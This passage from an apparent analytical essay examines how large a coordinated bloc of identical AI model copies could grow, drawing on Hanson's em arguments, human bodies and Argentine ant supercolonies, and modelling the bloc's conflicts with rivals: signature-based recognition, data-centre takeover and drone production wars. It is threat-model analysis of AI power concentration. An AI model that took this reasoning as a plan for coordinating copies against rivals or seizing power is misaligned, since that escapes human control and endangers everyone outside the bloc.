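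In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson pointed out that both evolution and human organisations achieve strong loyalty on small scales and much less on large ones. He argued that property rights, contracts and trade already bring most of the gains Shulman described, and that ems would need them anyway to deal with other clans. Shared values might therefore make organisations somewhat larger, but he saw no particular reason to expect organisations that span a civilisation. He also argued that different jobs suit different minds, and that the em that is best on average may be much worse at each job than the best specialist.

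In *Cooperate or Specialize*, Hanson added an argument from history. Strong family clans helped people cooperate in the farming era, but industrial economies had to suppress them because people who favoured their relatives were less willing to move to new cities and jobs or to treat their colleagues fairly. Firms and cities gave up this extra cooperation for flexibility and specialisation, and did far better overall. For the same reason, Hanson expected em firms and cities to avoid relying too heavily on any one clan.

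Some of this applies less well to AI models than to ems. Hanson assumed that nobody could usefully redesign a brain emulation beyond minor adjustments, whereas developers can train one model for a wide range of work. Human loyalty may also have weakened with scale because people's interests differ, but we have assumed that the agents in a bloc share the same interests. The argument about nepotism is stronger, but it describes resistance by outsiders instead of a cost inside the bloc. It holds only while the firms and cities that want to keep clans apart have the power to do so.

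### Bodies and ant supercolonies

Evolution has already produced very large cooperative groups. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) cite evolution's major transitions to argue that the old vision of one titanic AI mind is "almost certainly wrong". But one of those transitions was from single cells to bodies, and a body acts as a single unit.

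A human body has roughly 30 trillion cells, which all descend from one fertilised egg and have nearly the same genes. They specialise by using different genes, much as copies of a model specialise by having different contexts. Nerves and hormones coordinate the whole body, but most cells respond mainly to their neighbours and to what the blood brings them. Neurons in the brain make most of the body's quick decisions but are only about 0.3% of its cells. A very large group can therefore act as one even if only a small part of it coordinates tightly.

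Cells in a body can stop cooperating even though they start out identical. The immune system attacks cells with the wrong chemical marks on their surfaces, but cancer can develop when a cell's genes change so that it multiplies at the body's expense, often while its marks still identify it as part of the body. A bloc would face the same problem if a copy's values changed but its signature remained valid.

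A small "brain" could not direct a bloc's work in as much detail as a real brain directs a body. A muscle cell doesn't have to understand anything to contract when a signal arrives, but a copy that runs a factory has to make decisions that depend on facts the centre does not have.

Argentine ants show that a group can stay united over great distances without central control. Their largest colony stretches for 6,000 kilometres in Europe and 1,000 in California, and also occupies parts of Australia, New Zealand, Hawaii and Japan. *Supercolonies of billions in an invasive ant* (Moffett, 2012) says that it might contain a trillion ants in California alone. An ant carried from one of these regions to another joins the local ants' work after at most a brief inspection.

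In societies of chimpanzees or elephants, each member has to know all the others individually, and such societies rarely have more than about a hundred members. Ants check only whether another ant has the colony's odour, which is mostly genetic, so two ants that have never met can cooperate immediately. A digital signature would let copies of an AI agent recognise each other in a similar way.

The colony is at peace, but it is not tightly coordinated. Its nests constantly exchange ants, according to *Pathogen evasion of social immunity*, but individual workers do not go far. In one study Moffett cites, many workers travelled 40 metres in three days, which was as far as the researcher could measure. If news passed from ant to ant at that pace, it would take over 1,200 years to cross the European colony. One biologist has denied that any functional supercolony exists. Moffett replies that the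 ants recognise no boundary inside the colony. In *Native supercolonies of unrelated individuals in the invasive Argentine ant*, Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues (2006) define a supercolony as a group whose members do not fight but whose distant nests cannot cooperate directly.

Even this loose unity has made the ants very successful. Because they spend no effort fighting their neighbours, they can live at high densities and drive out other species. *The global expansion of a single ant supercolony* summarises earlier findings that each continent the ants have invaded has one vast supercolony and sometimes a few smaller ones.

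But ant supercolonies, unlike a bloc of copies, are not united by having identical members. Pedersen and colleagues sampled 158 nests in ten populations and found that nestmates were, on average, no more closely related than ants taken at random from the same supercolony. A supercolony's unity may not last either. In the ants' native Argentina, supercolonies are only 25 to 500 metres across, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that competition between them eliminates those in which selfish mutants have spread. The giant colonies abroad have few rivals, and ScienceNordic's *Ants in supercolonies defy evolution* reports that they cannot survive in the long run. A bloc could compare its members with a stored original, so it would not need rivals to stay united.

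Peace can also break down without any selfishness. Moffett describes an experiment in which contact with a certain cockroach, provided as food, led Argentine ants from the same colony to kill each other, apparently because it had changed their scent. A fault in a bloc's signature system could likewise make loyal copies treat one another as enemies. *Limited dispersal and an unexpected aggression pattern in a native supercolonial ant* (Hakala, Ittonen and colleagues, 2020) reports some aggression in another ant species, within what had looked like a single supercolony of more than 1,300 nests.

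### What does a loose bloc do badly?

A policy agreed in advance is of limited use in situations nobody foresaw. Suppose a bloc has agreed to retaliate against anyone who cuts its undersea cables, and a cable breaks. The northern divisions have seen a suspicious ship from one country, and the southern divisions have seen one from another. If each division follows the policy using its own evidence, the bloc will start two conflicts over one cable. The divisions could avoid this by pooling their evidence first, but they would have to wait for each other's reports and agree on what the reports meant.

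Loosely coordinated divisions also duplicate work when they choose their own projects. But the share of effort wasted need not grow with the bloc. If there are as many projects as divisions and each division picks one at random, about 37% of the projects are neglected, whether there are a thousand divisions or a million. This waste would limit the bloc's size only if the bloc ran short of different things worth doing. Numbering the divisions, so that each takes a different project, prevents duplication on known projects but not on opportunities that turn up later.

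Concentrating force is harder. Near San Diego, the giant ant colony fights three others along borders a few centimetres wide and kilometres long. Battles between two of the colonies kill more than a million ants each month. The giant colony cannot call on its workers in San Francisco, so a much smaller rival can match it wherever the two meet. Copies could send help far more quickly, but someone would still have to decide which divisions should leave their own work to help. A standing rule that the ten nearest divisions must help would save time, but an enemy that learned of the rule could draw them away with a false attack.

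### Do its rivals do any better?

Groups that oppose the bloc also have to read reports and send messages, and if their members have different aims, they have incentive costs as well. A bloc can therefore become less efficient as it grows and still be stronger than everyone else. It would reach an absolute limit on its size when adding another copy made it weaker than before, and a relative limit when further growth made it weaker compared with its rivals.

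Suppose that when *N* copies have to act together, they achieve as much as *N*^0.8 copies would with perfect coordination. A group of 100,000 is then worth 10,000 perfectly coordinated copies, and a group of a million is worth about 63,000. We can compare a bloc of a million with ten rival groups of 100,000 that would lose a further 20% to bargaining and mistrust if they formed an alliance.

| Type of work | One bloc of a million | Ten groups of 100,000 |
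|---|---|---|
| Each 100,000 copies can work separately | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| All million copies have to act together | 63,000 | 50,000 |

Although each member of the bloc achieves less when all act together, the bloc does at least as well as the ten groups on both types of work. It can match them on the first type because it can run its divisions separately, and loyal copies at the centre can keep a promise not to interfere. This example has neither an absolute nor a relative limit.

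This argument is weakest where it assumes that the bloc's opponents have to match its size. A single group of 100,000 is weaker than the bloc, but it can decide faster because it has fewer reports to combine and its members can be closer together. Whether deciding faster helps the group depends on the conflict.

### When does speed beat size?

Suppose a bloc has 1,000 data centres that all run the same software, and a small rival uses a flaw in it to take over one centre. Each captured centre joins the attack, so the number under the rival's control doubles every ten minutes. If the bloc takes half an hour to work out what is happening and cut the links between its centres, it loses eight of them, and if it takes an hour and 40 minutes, it loses them all. A bloc ten times as large would last only about 33 minutes longer, and might well need some of that extra time to reach a decision.

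Ten separate groups might do better here, because they would probably use different software and trust one another's machines less. A bloc could get the same advantages by giving its divisions different software and letting each centre disconnect without approval. If every centre disconnected for an hour once a year because of a false alarm, the bloc would lose only about 0.01% of its computing time. But the centres would still have to detect the attack, and a rule written for familiar attacks might not cover a new one.

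A long war of production favours the bloc. Suppose it has 1,000 factories that each make ten drones a day, but wastes half the drones because divisions duplicate orders or send drones to the wrong place. An enemy alliance has 200 factories of the same kind and wastes only 10%. The bloc then gets 5,000 useful drones a day, and the alliance gets 1,800. If each drone can destroy one enemy drone, the bloc's lead grows by 3,200 a day.

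The bloc can withstand a slow start in such a war. If a surprise attack destroyed half its factories, it would still produce 2,500 useful drones a day. The alliance would have to destroy 640 of the 1,000 factories to match the bloc's useful output. With all its factories intact, the bloc would lose its lead only if it wasted more than 82% of its output. Poor coordination would create a relative limit here only if waste grew so quickly with size that it cancelled the gain from more factories.

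The same war could begin with an attack on the software that runs the factories. If the attack reached all of them before the bloc responded, its greater capacity would not help. Separate systems could confine the damage to a few divisions, so that the rest could keep producing while the bloc worked out a response.
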